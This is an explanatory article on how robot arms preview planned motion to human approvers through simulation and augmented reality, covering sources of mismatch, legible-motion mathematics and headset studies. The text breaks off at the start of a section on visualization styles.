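# Previewing robot motion to human approvers through simulation and augmented reality

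## What a motion preview is and where it can go wrong

A motion preview shows a person how a robot will probably move before it does. The preview can be a line in the air along the gripper's route, a transparent copy of the arm that moves ahead of the real one, a run in a simulator, or a generated video. The person who then accepts, rejects or interrupts the motion is the approver.

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint and, usually, a gripper at the end. To move the gripper to a point, the control software has to find an angle for every joint. Several sets of angles often reach the same point, but some could make the arm's elbow hit an obstacle, such as a shelf. A trajectory is a path with timing, which specifies where each joint or the gripper should be at each moment.

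Operators use previews to catch such problems early. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives an example from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US competition in which teams steered robots through disaster-response tasks such as getting out of a car. One team inspected a preview of its robot's next motions before running them, because a fall would have lost the competition.

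A preview helps only if the robot then does what the person saw. The gap between approved and executed motion can range from a few millimetres to an entirely different route.

### One motion, a stop button, or the whole policy

Suppose a robot arm on a table has to fetch a cup. A tall glass stands between the gripper and the cup, and the approver sits at the left side of the table. The arm can go around the glass on the left, close to the approver's hands, or on the right, where nobody sits. Roboticists call such distinct ways of doing one task "modes". The preview shows the gripper passing on the right with 20 mm to spare.

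The approver decides whether the arm may make this motion, from this starting position, with the cup and the glass where they now stand. The drawing limits what the approver can check. For instance, a line that traces only the gripper does not show where the elbow will go. Approval does not extend to the next cup, or to the same cup after someone has moved the glass.

A person who watches a robot with a hand on the stop button has no forecast of its motion. By the time they see the gripper drift towards a glass and press the button, the arm is already moving and needs time to halt. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of operator who take over from a robot by hand. Reactive operators judge what the robot is doing, while proactive operators judge a display of what it is about to do.

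Someone also has to be watching to stop a bad motion. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robot arms controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6 models, reports that the motion-planning software occasionally returned an unstable plan that swept the arm across the table before the model received another image. The fix was to run only the first 20 control steps of any plan, about 0.8 seconds of motion, and discard the rest. This shortens a bad motion but doesn't show it to anyone beforehand. An arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second still covers 20 cm in that time, which may be enough to hit a nearby glass.

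Approving a policy for general use is a much broader decision. A policy is a learned program that turns camera images, the robot's own state and an instruction into actions. Whoever approves it is accepting its behaviour on cups and tables that nobody has set out yet, so the evidence has to be statistical, such as a success rate over many rollouts (complete runs). Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robotics, point out that a newly trained policy needs validation before release, and that release does not by itself activate the policy on any robot. A policy that fetched the cup in 24 of 25 rollouts might pass such a test and still knock over this glass today.

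### A stored trajectory and a policy that re-queries

How useful a preview is depends heavily on how the robot's motion is generated. In the simpler case, software computes the whole trajectory once and the robot plays it back. *ERUPT* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2025) presents a headset tool of this type. The user drags a virtual arm to the goal, and MoveIt, an open-source planning program, searches for a route that avoids the obstacles in its model of the scene. The headset then shows a virtual arm following the route while the user walks around it. If satisfied, the user presses a button to send the planned trajectory to the real robot's controller.

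Many planners search randomly, so two requests for the same cup can return different routes. This doesn't affect the approval, because the random search happens before the preview and the robot follows the route the approver saw. Moving obstacles are more of a problem, and ERUPT supports only static ones. If someone slides the glass to the right after the approver has pressed the button, the robot still follows the stored trajectory through the place where the gap used to be.

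StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, although the approver is a model, GPT-6 Astra, and the arm is simulated. The software plans a complete sequence of movements and pauses the simulation while the model inspects the drawn paths. It then replays the planned motion without replanning. After each movement, it compares the gripper's position with the preview and, by default, halts the arm if they differ by more than 10 mm or 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees). StellarEdge AI acknowledges the limit of this approach: "Preview fixes what will be executed, but not how the world will respond." Because the check comes at the end of a movement, an arm that clips the glass halfway through may halt only after knocking it over. On a real table, the scene also cannot be paused while the approver decides.

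A learned policy usually has no stored route to the cup. It takes the current camera images and outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries out part of the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the policy outputs a new chunk before the old one has run out. Requesting a new chunk is called a re-query.

The arm in *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) works this way, using a version of π0.5, a policy with publicly available weights. Each chunk holds 25 actions. The arm performs 12.5 actions a second, and the policy outputs a new chunk every 10 actions. Each chunk therefore covers two seconds of motion, but the arm performs only the first 0.8 seconds. If fetching the cup takes eight seconds, the policy outputs ten chunks. A preview of the first chunk would cover a quarter of the trip, and the arm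 would follow less than half of that preview before the next chunk replaced it.

Many policies are also stochastic. They draw their actions from a probability distribution, so they can produce different motions in the same situation. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a well-known design that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a sequence of actions. In one test, pushing a T-shaped block, the gripper could go round the block on the left or the right from the same position, though it kept to one side within any one rollout. The random draw can come after a person approves the preview, so the arm may take a different route from the one approved. How often this happens depends on the odds of each draw and the number of draws in a run.

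Re-querying gives the policy new images to work from, so it has a chance of steering around the glass if somebody moves it. An engineer can instead make the robot execute the whole previewed chunk, which brings the motion closer to what the approver saw but makes the robot slower to respond to changes.

### Simulation, digital twins, world models and augmented reality

Simulations, digital twins and world models can all predict motion and its effects. Augmented reality displays a prediction that came from somewhere else.

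A simulation is a program that computes what would happen in a scene from a description of its shapes, weights, friction and motor strength. It can show whether the arm, on a given route, would hit the glass as described, and whether that glass would fall over.

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular robot and its surroundings that must stay synchronized with them. The final draft of ISO's *Automation systems and integration* (2021), the first part of the standard ISO 23247, defines it as a "fit for purpose digital representation" of a physical thing, "with synchronization between the element and its digital representation". The published version also lists synchronization as a requirement. Portail Qualité's *Digital Twin* (2023), a plain-language summary of the standard, specifies only "an appropriate rate of synchronization". For the cup, that would mean updating the virtual glass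 before the arm gets there. A digital twin can show the route among objects where the sensors last found them. If someone moves the real glass and the virtual one stays put, the preview shows the route through an outdated scene.

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, often as video. It picks up from its training data how glasses tend to behave, so engineers do not enter the weight of the glass. It can show the arm reaching, the glass lifting and the water sloshing, including effects that nobody thought to put into a simulator, but it can also produce a convincing video of something that would not happen.

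Augmented reality places computer graphics in a person's view of the real scene, through a headset, a phone or a projector. Some authors use "mixed reality" to mean much the same thing. Augmented reality can show the route in place on the real table, next to the real glass. *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) adds the robot's internal state and the volume of space that people should keep out of. The main argument for a headset over a screen is that it conveys depth. Jiang and colleagues note that a flat image makes it difficult to judge how far away a drawn path is.

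### Five places where approved and executed motion part

1. The display is misplaced or mistimed. The headset draws the route 10 mm too far to the right, so the 20 mm of clearance that the approver sees is 10 mm on the table.
2. The simulator is wrong about the world. In the simulation the gripper holds the cup, but the real cup is wet and slips out of the fingers into the glass.
3. The policy draws a different sample. The preview goes round the glass on the right, and the run that follows, from the same camera image, goes round on the left.
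4. The policy re-queries after the scene has changed. Someone nudges the glass while the arm is on its way, and the next chunk takes the arm along a route that the approver never saw.
5. The person misreads the preview. From the approver's chair the drawn line seems to pass behind the glass, when in fact it goes through it.

If the robot will replay a stored trajectory, the preview can mislead because of errors in the display or simulator, or because the approver misreads it. If a learned policy will be queried again during execution, the motion can also differ from the preview because the scene has changed or, if the policy is stochastic, because it samples a different action.

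Display errors are the easiest to quantify. *How Accurate is the Positioning in VR?* (2024) tested two older headsets on a robot that repeated the same movements, and found mean position errors of about 2 mm for the Quest 2 and 3 mm for the Quest Pro, with maxima above 8 mm. Aligning a headset with a separate camera also leaves an error, which was 3.6 mm in *A Mixed Reality System for Robust Manikin Localization in Childbirth Training* (2026). Errors of this size matter little when the robot has 20 mm of clearance, but they matter a lot when its fingers must close on a thin handle. A participant in *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (2021) found the offset between the drawn gripper and the real one distracting at times, then got used to it. A viewer who gets used to an offset may also stop allowing for it.

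Delay varies far more. When Ngui and colleagues added an object in the headset, the planning software took an average of 38 milliseconds to acknowledge a simple cube and 1.7 seconds to acknowledge a detailed shape of 20,000 triangles. They think a planning request is unlikely to be processed before such an update, but the delays are their own measurements and they ran no user study.

Contact is a frequent cause of simulator errors. According to StellarEdge AI, an unobstructed arm follows its preview closely, so a deviation almost always means that the robot has touched something. The same team found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 76.2% of test episodes when the simulator let it move objects directly along a chosen route, but in 22.5% when it had to use the arm through a standard interface. Typical failures were grasps that missed by a few millimetres, objects that fell on the way, and collisions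 with the rim of a container. A preview that draws only the gripper's path would look fine in many of these cases.

A single preview also leaves out the other paths the policy might have produced. An approver who sees one path passing to the right of a glass cannot tell whether the others would have gone the same way. *EVE* (2025) draws five possible gripper paths per arm, all from one policy, on one camera image, and has a second AI model pick one or reject them all.

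The scene can change even if no bystander disturbs it. Gao and colleagues observe that the robot and its surroundings keep changing while the software processes the last measurements, so a target can be out of date before the arm starts moving towards it. The approver's thinking time adds to that delay.

*Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017) shows how to measure misreading of a robot's motion. Thirty-two novices judged whether each of 14 arm motions would hit blocks on a table, some of them hidden behind others, and the experimenters counted both missed collisions and false alarms. A better display can reduce such mistakes, and so can changing the motion itself. Legible motion lets an observer quickly infer the robot's goal, while predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects.

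## Robot motion designed to be read: legibility and predictability

A robot arm can show where it is going through the shape of its path, without any display. People do this too. Someone reaching for one of two cups usually gives away which one they want before they touch it. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) modeled this mathematically for robots and found that the most predictable motion is not always the most legible. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) give the full derivation and a method for generating both kinds of motion.

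Dragan and Srinivasa compare predictable motion to the usual scrawl people use in a diary, and legible motion to the more careful handwriting they use when a stranger has to read it.

An approver who has asked for the only cup on the table already knows the goal and will mostly want the arm to move as expected. If there are two cups, the approver may also want to check that the robot is going for the right one, so legibility also matters.

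### From a partial path to a likely goal

The mathematics assumes that observers expect a robot to move efficiently, which psychologists call the principle of rational action. Write $\xi$ for a trajectory and $C[\xi]$ for its cost, a number that grows as the motion becomes less efficient. The cost could simply be the length of the path. For a known goal, the most predictable trajectory is the cheapest one that gets there, and the predictability score is

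$$\text{predictability}(\xi) = e^{-C[\xi]}$$

The score lies between 0 and 1, and each extra unit of cost divides it by $e$, about 2.72.

Now suppose the observer does not know the goal. The arm started at $S$ and has reached $Q$, and the observer has seen the partial path between them, $\xi_{S\to Q}$. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the arm is heading for a particular goal $G$:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto P(\xi_{S\to Q} \mid G)\,P(G)$$

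Here $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought goal $G$ was before the arm moved, and $P(\xi_{S\to Q} \mid G)$ is how likely this partial path would be if $G$ were the goal. The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to".

To find that second quantity, imagine every possible route from $S$ to $G$ and give each one a probability that shrinks exponentially with its cost. The likelihood of the partial path is the share of the total probability that belongs to routes beginning with it. Adding up infinitely many routes is impractical, so Dragan and Srinivasa let the cheapest route stand in for all the others. This gives

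$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\frac{e^{-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]\,-\,V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}\;P(G)$$

where $V_G(Q)$ is the cost of the cheapest route from the current position to the goal, $V_G(S)$ is the same cost from the start, and $Z$ makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The fraction compares the cost of reaching $G$ by way of the observed path with the cost of going there directly. A goal becomes unlikely when the arm has gone out of its way to get there.

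Write $p(t)$ for the probability that this formula gives to the true goal when the observer has watched the motion up to time $t$. Legibility is a weighted average of $p(t)$ over the whole motion, which lasts from 0 to $T$:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T f(t)\,p(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ makes early moments count for more. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest $f(t) = T - t$, so a path that makes its goal clear in the first second scores higher than one that does so only in the last.

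### A worked example with two cups

In this example, a gripper starts at (0, 0) and two cups are at (0.1, 0.5) and (−0.1, 0.5), in metres. The arm is going to the first cup. The cost of a path is 20 times its length in metres, and the observer initially considers both cups equally likely to be the target.

Most of the formula cancels because the cost of the path so far is the same whichever cup the arm is heading for, and both cups are equally far from the start. So the observer's guess depends only on how far each cup is from the gripper's current position.

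Halfway along the straight line to the first cup, the gripper is at (0.05, 0.25). The first cup is 0.255 m away and the second is 0.292 m away, so the remaining costs are 5.10 and 5.83. The probability of the first cup is

$$\frac{e^{-5.10}}{e^{-5.10}+e^{-5.83}} \approx 0.68$$

If the gripper instead bends to the right and passes through (0.10, 0.25), the cups are 0.250 m and 0.320 m away, the costs are 5.00 and 6.40, and the probability of the first cup rises to 0.80. The whole trip lengthens from 0.510 m to 0.519 m, or about 2%. The extra 9 mm adds 0.19 to the cost, which lowers the predictability score by 17%.

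If the gripper moves at a constant speed along each path, the observer's confidence in the first cup develops like this:

| Share of trip completed | Straight path | Path through (0.10, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With the weight $T - t$, the legibility score is 0.62 for the straight path and 0.67 for the bent one.

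These probabilities depend on the figure of 20 per metre, which sets how strongly the observer reacts to a detour. At 10 per metre, the same two midpoints would give 0.59 and 0.67. Experiments have to establish which figure fits real observers, and it may differ from person to person.

To generate legible motion, Dragan and Srinivasa start from the most predictable path and repeatedly shift its points in whichever direction raises the legibility score. This produces exaggerated movements, like those animators have long used for clarity, although the software has no rule about exaggeration.

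Dragan and Srinivasa's examples also use a different cost, based on the square of the speed. With that cost and two goals, the legibility score keeps improving as the path swings further out. In the cup example, a route through (0.20, 0.25) would raise the observer's confidence to 0.92, but it is 16% longer than the straight line. Someone who saw the arm swing that wide might decide that it was broken or going somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the cost, $C[\xi] \le \beta$, and call this limit a trust region. They tested it on novices in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013). Exaggerated motion was easier to read within the cap, but beyond it people became confused and less confident about what the robot intended.

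Other objects in the scene also limit the method. If three cups stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because any bend points towards a neighbour. Obstacles are a more serious problem. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulated examples, the optimisation pushed the path closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, because that side made the goal clearer. An approver worried about the robot hitting a tall glass would not want it to pass that close.

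### What people made of the motion

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of reaches for one of two objects placed close together. The videos showed a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human with the head cropped out so that viewers could not infer the target from gaze. For each of the three, they prepared one path that scored higher on predictability and one that scored higher on legibility.

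One group, who knew the goal, imagined and drew the path they expected, then watched a video and rated how well it matched on a scale from 1 to 7. The predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on average than the legible ones. A separate group did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they could identify it. Correct guesses scored more points the earlier they were made, and wrong guesses scored zero. The legible paths averaged 6.75 points and the predictable ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences between the path types were statistically significant but small, with the type of path explaining about 2% of the variation in each measure.

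The theory failed for HERB in the predictability test, where people found its "legible" path about as expected as the direct one. The experimenters then asked five local novices how they thought HERB would move, and each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The cost function in the formula was a guess about what people expect, and people may not share a single expectation of how an unfamiliar robot will move.

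Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose estimating people's expectations directly. An engineer would collect demonstrations of motions that people would choose or endorse for a task, fit a probability distribution to them, and give less weight to motions that made people step in and correct the robot. Pagliarani and colleagues say the estimates would still need checking against what people report and do.

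*Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024) tested legibility in harder scenes than two objects on an empty table. Forty people watched real Baxter robots reach for objects, first among five in a row and then among 20 crowded together. The arm paused partway, and participants ranked the objects they thought it was reaching for. They were fairly sure with five objects. With 20, their first guesses were significantly further from the right object under both of the legible motion planners tested. The crowded table had more objects and less space between them, so the study cannot separate the two effects, but part of the drop in accuracy must come from having more wrong answers to choose from.

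One planner designed for clutter pulls the gripper towards the target and pushes it away from everything else, with a strength that depends on how cluttered the table is. People guessed the target better with this planner than with an established one when the table was crowded, and equally well with both when it was tidy. Many participants disliked its sharp turns, and many found the pauses confusing, although the pauses were part of the experiment rather than the planner.

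Legibility scores are only a rough guide to what people see. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) compared ten published ways of scoring legibility, including Dragan and Srinivasa's. They filmed a real arm making eight different reaches among three objects, then showed each of 640 online participants the first 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of one reach and asked them to guess the target at each stage. They treated the share of correct guesses as the clip's true legibility and tested whether each formula ranked the clips in the same order.

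Most formulas' rankings matched people's only moderately, with rank correlations around 0.5, where 1 means the same order. The formula that matched best used people's guesses as part of its score, which defeats the purpose of a formula. Several formulas ranked the clips backwards because they also penalised long paths, and a clip that shows more of the reach contains a longer path.

A second experiment showed 102 people half-finished reaches in a simulator, filmed from three angles. The angle changed how often they guessed correctly, yet eight of the ten formulas ignore it. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa had already criticised legible motion planners for assuming an observer who sees everything. Their version scores the path as it appears from where the observer stands. Dragan and Srinivasa's original formula rated the straight reach in the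 experiment as more legible, but the participants disagreed. The experiment compared only two reaches, so this is weak evidence about the formula in general.

### Does legible motion help people catch mistakes?

Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that legible and predictable motion improved performance and trust when people carried out a physical task with a robot. The results are less encouraging when people supervise a robot instead of working next to it.

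Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to stand beside an arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 placements and could grab the arm and guide it whenever they thought it was going wrong. The arm was either competent, heading for the right hole in 75% of trials, or incompetent, doing so in 25%. Its motion was legible, predictable, or deliberately misleading, moving first towards holes other than its target. Each of the six combinations had ten participants.

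This task is close to an approver's job, because the participants knew where each shape belonged and judged whether the arm was taking it there. Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately they judged, but the robot's competence did. People failed to correct 11% of the incompetent arm's mistakes but only 3% of the competent arm's. They also interfered with 10% of the competent arm's good placements, compared with 2% of the incompetent arm's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

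Wang and colleagues say that, with only ten people per combination, they may have missed a real effect of legibility. Still, people corrected the arm at almost the same point whether it moved legibly or predictably. When the arm was competent, they stepped in with 16% of the path left for legible motion and 14% for predictable motion. When it was not, the figures were 4% and 5%.

The kind of mistake the arm made may explain some of this. In half of the planned failures, it aimed for a hole of the wrong colour, which a legible path ought to reveal early. In the other half, it aimed for a spot near the correct hole. Those paths look much like correct ones until the end, and exaggerating the approach does not help people tell them apart.

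### Learned policies steered towards legible motion

Unlike the planners above, which compute a path from a formula, a learned policy picks up its motions from examples, so engineers have to influence it during training or while it generates actions. One approach is to train it with a human partner. Grizou describes earlier work with Baptiste Busch and others that rewarded a robot for finishing a joint task quickly. A partner who recognised the robot's intention sooner could start their own part sooner, so the reward indirectly favoured legible motion.

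Recent work on legible motion builds on diffusion policies, which generate robot actions by refining noise. One method, Legibility Diffuser, steers the path away from the wrong object during this refinement while still heading for the right one. An engineer has to set the strength of the steering by hand, and the method exaggerates the motion even when the goal is already obvious.

Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, present a robot policy that switches between legible and efficient motion according to the scene. They first train an ordinary diffusion policy on 200 simulated demonstrations of reaching for one of two blocks, along paths that range from nearly straight to strongly curved. Then they freeze its weights and train two small add-on networks, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations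 and the other on the most efficient fifth. Each network learns to adjust the frozen policy's internal signals so that the policy's output resembles those examples.

When the robot runs, the software uses a simple geometric test to choose between the legible and efficient add-ons. It draws an ellipse around the region between the gripper and its target. If the other block lies inside the ellipse, the software uses the legible add-on, and otherwise it uses the efficient one.

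Jacquet Crétides and colleagues measured legibility with a formula, the detachment score, which adds up the gripper's distance from the wrong block and gives more weight to early moments. When the blocks were close together, the legible add-on raised this score from 0.52 to 0.70 and lowered path efficiency from 0.67 to 0.43. When the blocks were far apart, the efficient add-on raised path efficiency from 0.65 to 0.80. The robot reached its target in more than 98% of runs.

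The same policy also ran on a real arm, which took an average of 5 seconds to generate its motion. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues left tests with human observers to future work. Those tests matter because the detachment score does not account for what a person would believe. A path that swings away from the wrong block scores well even if it swings towards the approver's hands.

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) replaces the switch with a dial that runs from −1 (as ambiguous as possible) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (as legible as possible). Shi and colleagues generate a wide range of curved paths, rank them by a formula similar to Dragan and Srinivasa's, and train one diffusion model to produce a path for any setting of the dial. A second model converts the path into actions. In a simulated arm task with the dial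 at 1, the motion scored 3.88 on distance from the wrong block, about the same as Legibility Diffuser (3.85). An ordinary diffusion policy scored 3.05, and the most legible demonstrations scored 3.94. Shi and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and have not yet tested it on people.

The two-part design would suit a preview because the software produces a path before it produces any actions. Someone could draw that path on a screen and ask for approval while the arm is still at rest, though Shi and colleagues do not use it this way.

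Steering a policy can also make its motion less varied. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues show that an ordinary diffusion policy produces paths across the whole range of the demonstrations, while Legibility Diffuser produces only the most legible kind. If a policy produces only one kind of path, the motion it makes after a preview is more likely to resemble the previewed one. Neither team measured how far apart two runs from the same starting position ended up, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

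### Legible motion in a recorded preview

Legible motion has a drawback as a substitute for a preview because the arm must already be moving. In the worked example, an observer who wants to be 90% sure that the arm is reaching for the cup has to wait until the straight path is about 82% complete, or the bent path about 75%. If the trip takes eight seconds either way, the bent path lets the observer reach that certainty about half a second sooner.

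Legible motion reveals the goal but leaves much of the path uncertain. In HERB's videos, the experimenters kept the elbow position the same in both versions, so the results cannot show whether people would have foreseen where the elbow went. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a robot with an obvious goal can still surprise people by changing its plan abruptly or by jittering. A policy that re-queries several times on the way to the cup could cause either problem at each query.

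A recording removes the first problem, since the approver watches the motion before it happens. It also removes much of the need for legibility, because a preview that runs all the way to the cup shows which cup the arm will reach for, even if the first half of the motion is ambiguous. The approver still has to judge whether the route is safe and sensible, and predictable motion probably makes that easier. A strange detour stands out if the arm normally goes straight, but if the arm often exaggerates its motion, the approver has to decide whether a wide swing is a signal or a mistake.

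Legibility could help more when the preview is short. The headset-controlled arm described earlier outputs two seconds of motion at a time, about a quarter of an eight-second trip. After seeing a quarter of the straight path, an observer would assign the correct cup a probability of only 0.56, barely above chance, compared with 0.62 for the bent path. A wider bend would raise the probability further but make the route stranger.

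The video experiments by Dragan and Srinivasa and by Wallkotter and colleagues show that people can infer from recorded motion which object an arm is reaching for. Participants did not have to accept or reject a motion that a robot would then carry out, so these studies don't show whether legibility improves that decision. A direct test could show approvers straight and exaggerated versions of the same reaches, include some that go to the wrong cup or clip the glass, and count the bad motions they accept and the good ones they refuse.

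Such a test would also need to control the camera angle, because software can render a preview from the angle that separates the two cups most clearly, while a person beside a live robot sees it from wherever they are standing.

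## Headset and phone displays of planned motion

A see-through headset can draw a planned motion in the room, so the approver can change the viewing angle by walking around the table. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) describe a complete system of this kind, and an experiment on how well people could read its display, in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*.

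### From a motion planner to a ghost arm

The system connects Baxter, a two-armed robot, to Microsoft's HoloLens headset. The robot and the headset use different coordinate systems, so the user aligns them by dragging a life-size virtual Baxter by hand until it lines up with the real one. The software can then convert any position near the robot into a position in the headset's view.

A request goes through four steps:

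1. The user drags a virtual gripper to the place where the real one should end up, and turns it to the right angle.
2. The user says "plan". The headset sends the goal over a wireless network to MoveIt, the planning program that ERUPT also uses. MoveIt searches for a route from the arm's current position and returns a list of joint angles, each with a time.
3. The headset draws the arm in those positions, in place on the real table.
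4. The user says "move" and the robot performs the motion. Alternatively, the user asks for another plan or shifts the goal.

Only joint angles are sent back to the headset. The headset software has its own 3D model of Baxter, so it can calculate where every link would be for each set of angles and show the elbow as well as the gripper in the preview.

MoveIt's search is random, and Rosen and colleagues say that a user who asks again would be very unlikely to see the same trajectory. Someone who rejects a plan therefore gets a new random plan, not a corrected version of the old one. As with ERUPT, the robot follows the displayed trajectory once the user approves it.

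Rosen and colleagues first showed the motion as a virtual arm playing it in a loop, but early users had to watch the loop several times to inspect the whole path. A line along the gripper's route would be quick to read but would not show how the elbow moves. A continuous trail of arm positions would look cluttered and overload the headset. They settled on a row of separate blue arms, spaced along the path, that shade from light to dark in the direction of travel.

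They also had to simplify the virtual arms because the HoloLens could not draw enough detail. If the drawing falls behind, the headset loses track of its position, and the virtual arms no longer line up with the real scene.

### Judging whether the arm will hit something

The experiment tested only whether people could interpret the preview. Nobody set a goal, and no robot carried out a motion that a participant had approved. Rosen and colleagues used recorded trajectories so that all 32 novices judged the same 14 motions. Participants did not know that seven of the motions hit blocks on the table and seven did not.

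Each participant judged the motions in three ways. In the first, they watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision. In the second, they sat at a monitor that showed a model of the robot, the trail of future arm positions and a 3D scan of the table. They turned the view with a mouse and keyboard. In the third, they wore the HoloLens, saw the same trail among the real blocks and could walk around it. The real arm stayed still while people used the monitor or the headset.

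*Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, the first report of the experiment, gives these averages:

| | Headset | Monitor | Stop button, no display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Time per motion | 11.95 s | 19.39 s | not comparable |
| Workload (0 to 100, lower is easier) | 35.4 | 42.3 | 37.1 |
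| "I felt I could accurately predict collisions" (1 to 7) | 5.28 | 3.38 | 4.06 |

The second row corrects for people's habits. Someone who calls every motion a collision gets half of the answers right without looking. Psychologists therefore use the measure

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of colliding motions that a person flags, $F$ is the share of harmless motions that the person flags by mistake, and $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Someone who flags everything has $H = F$ and scores 0. Someone who flags 80% of the collisions and 20% of the harmless motions scores 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, slightly below the average headset user.

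The headset beat both alternatives on accuracy and on $d'$, and the differences were statistically significant. The monitor did not do significantly better than the stop button on either measure. Headset users also decided 38% faster than monitor users. (The first report says 62%, but 11.95 seconds is 62% of 19.39 seconds, so that figure is the share of the time that remained. The 2019 article has the correct one.)

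Workload was significantly lower with the headset than with the monitor, but not significantly lower than with the stop button. On a usability questionnaire, people scored the stop button at 38.9, the headset at 37.9 and the monitor at 28.3. Many complained that steering the view with a mouse was awkward and confusing.

The comparison between headset and monitor is stronger than the comparison with the stop button, because half of the participants used the headset first and half used the monitor first, but everyone used the stop button before either. Participants had already judged the same 14 motions at least once before they put on the headset, so practice may explain part of the rise from 60% with the stop button to 76% with the headset. With the stop button, they also had to decide while the arm was moving.

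Headset users still got about one motion in four wrong. One possible cause is that the HoloLens did not hide virtual objects behind real ones. If a virtual arm should have passed behind a tower of blocks, the headset drew it in front, which removes a cue people use to judge depth. Rosen and colleagues mention this limitation, along with the headset's small field of view, but did not measure how many errors it caused.

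Half of the motions in the experiment were bad, which is far more than a working planner should produce. Suppose instead that 2% of plans would hit something, perhaps because the planner's model of the scene lacks an object, and that the approver is right 76% of the time about good and bad plans alike. Out of 1,000 plans, 20 are bad, and the approver refuses about 15 of them. The approver also refuses about 235 of the 980 good plans. About 750 plans go ahead, and about 5 of them, or roughly 0.6%, hit something.

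In this example, the preview cuts the collision rate by about two thirds, but 94% of the refusals are unnecessary. An approver who noticed this might start accepting plans more readily, which would let more bad ones through. The experiment could not reveal such a change because bad motions were common and mistakes had no consequences.

An approver can spend 12 seconds judging a stored trajectory if nothing in the scene moves. That would be far too long for a policy like the headset-controlled one described earlier, which outputs a new chunk of actions every 0.8 seconds.

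### What the robot does after approval

*Increasing Robot Autonomy via Motion Planning and an Augmented Reality Interface* (Hernández, Sobti and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that leaves more decisions to the planner. The user wears a Magic Leap headset and works with Fetch, a robot with one arm on a wheeled base. To request a can, the user takes a virtual can from a menu and puts it on the real table. The user can also draw a box around the virtual can to set how far from that spot the robot may place the real one, and choose whether it may face any direction.

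The software splits the request into four motions: driving to the shelf, grasping a can, driving to the table and putting the can down. Each motion has many acceptable end positions. For example, the robot could grasp any can of the right type, from the top or from the side. The planner picks a sample of these end positions and grows a branching search towards them from the robot's current position. It tries an end position more often when a branch makes progress towards it and less often when a branch fails, so it tends to choose a can that is easy to reach.

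The headset then plays an animation of a virtual Fetch making the motion, starting from where the real one stands. The user can approve the motion, ask for a different one or abort. This lets the user check choices they never specified, such as which of the cans the robot takes and from which side. The user can also let the robot complete the whole task without approval.

If the robot senses nothing new on the way, it executes the motion the user approved. While the robot moves, the software checks the rest of the plan against what the sensors have found. If a chair missing from the robot's map blocks the route, the planner keeps the part of the plan that is still clear and searches for a way to complete it, possibly with a different end position. Hernández and colleagues describe no second preview for such a change, so the approver would find out only by watching the robot.

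This gap is narrower than the one a learned policy can produce, because the Fetch changes its plan only when its sensors detect an obstacle. To make the approval cover every motion, an engineer could have the Fetch stop and show the new plan whenever it replans.

Hernández and colleagues demonstrated the system by having the robot fetch single objects and stack three wooden cylinders. They left user studies to future work, so the demonstrations do not show whether an animated preview helps people reject bad plans.

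### Lines, ghost arms and volumes

Rosen and colleagues compared devices but used the same kind of drawing on both. *Exploring Augmented Reality Visualizations for Communicating Robot Intent in Robotic Ultrasound*, by Schreiter, Tan and colleagues, summarises two studies that varied the drawing and adds a small study of its own.

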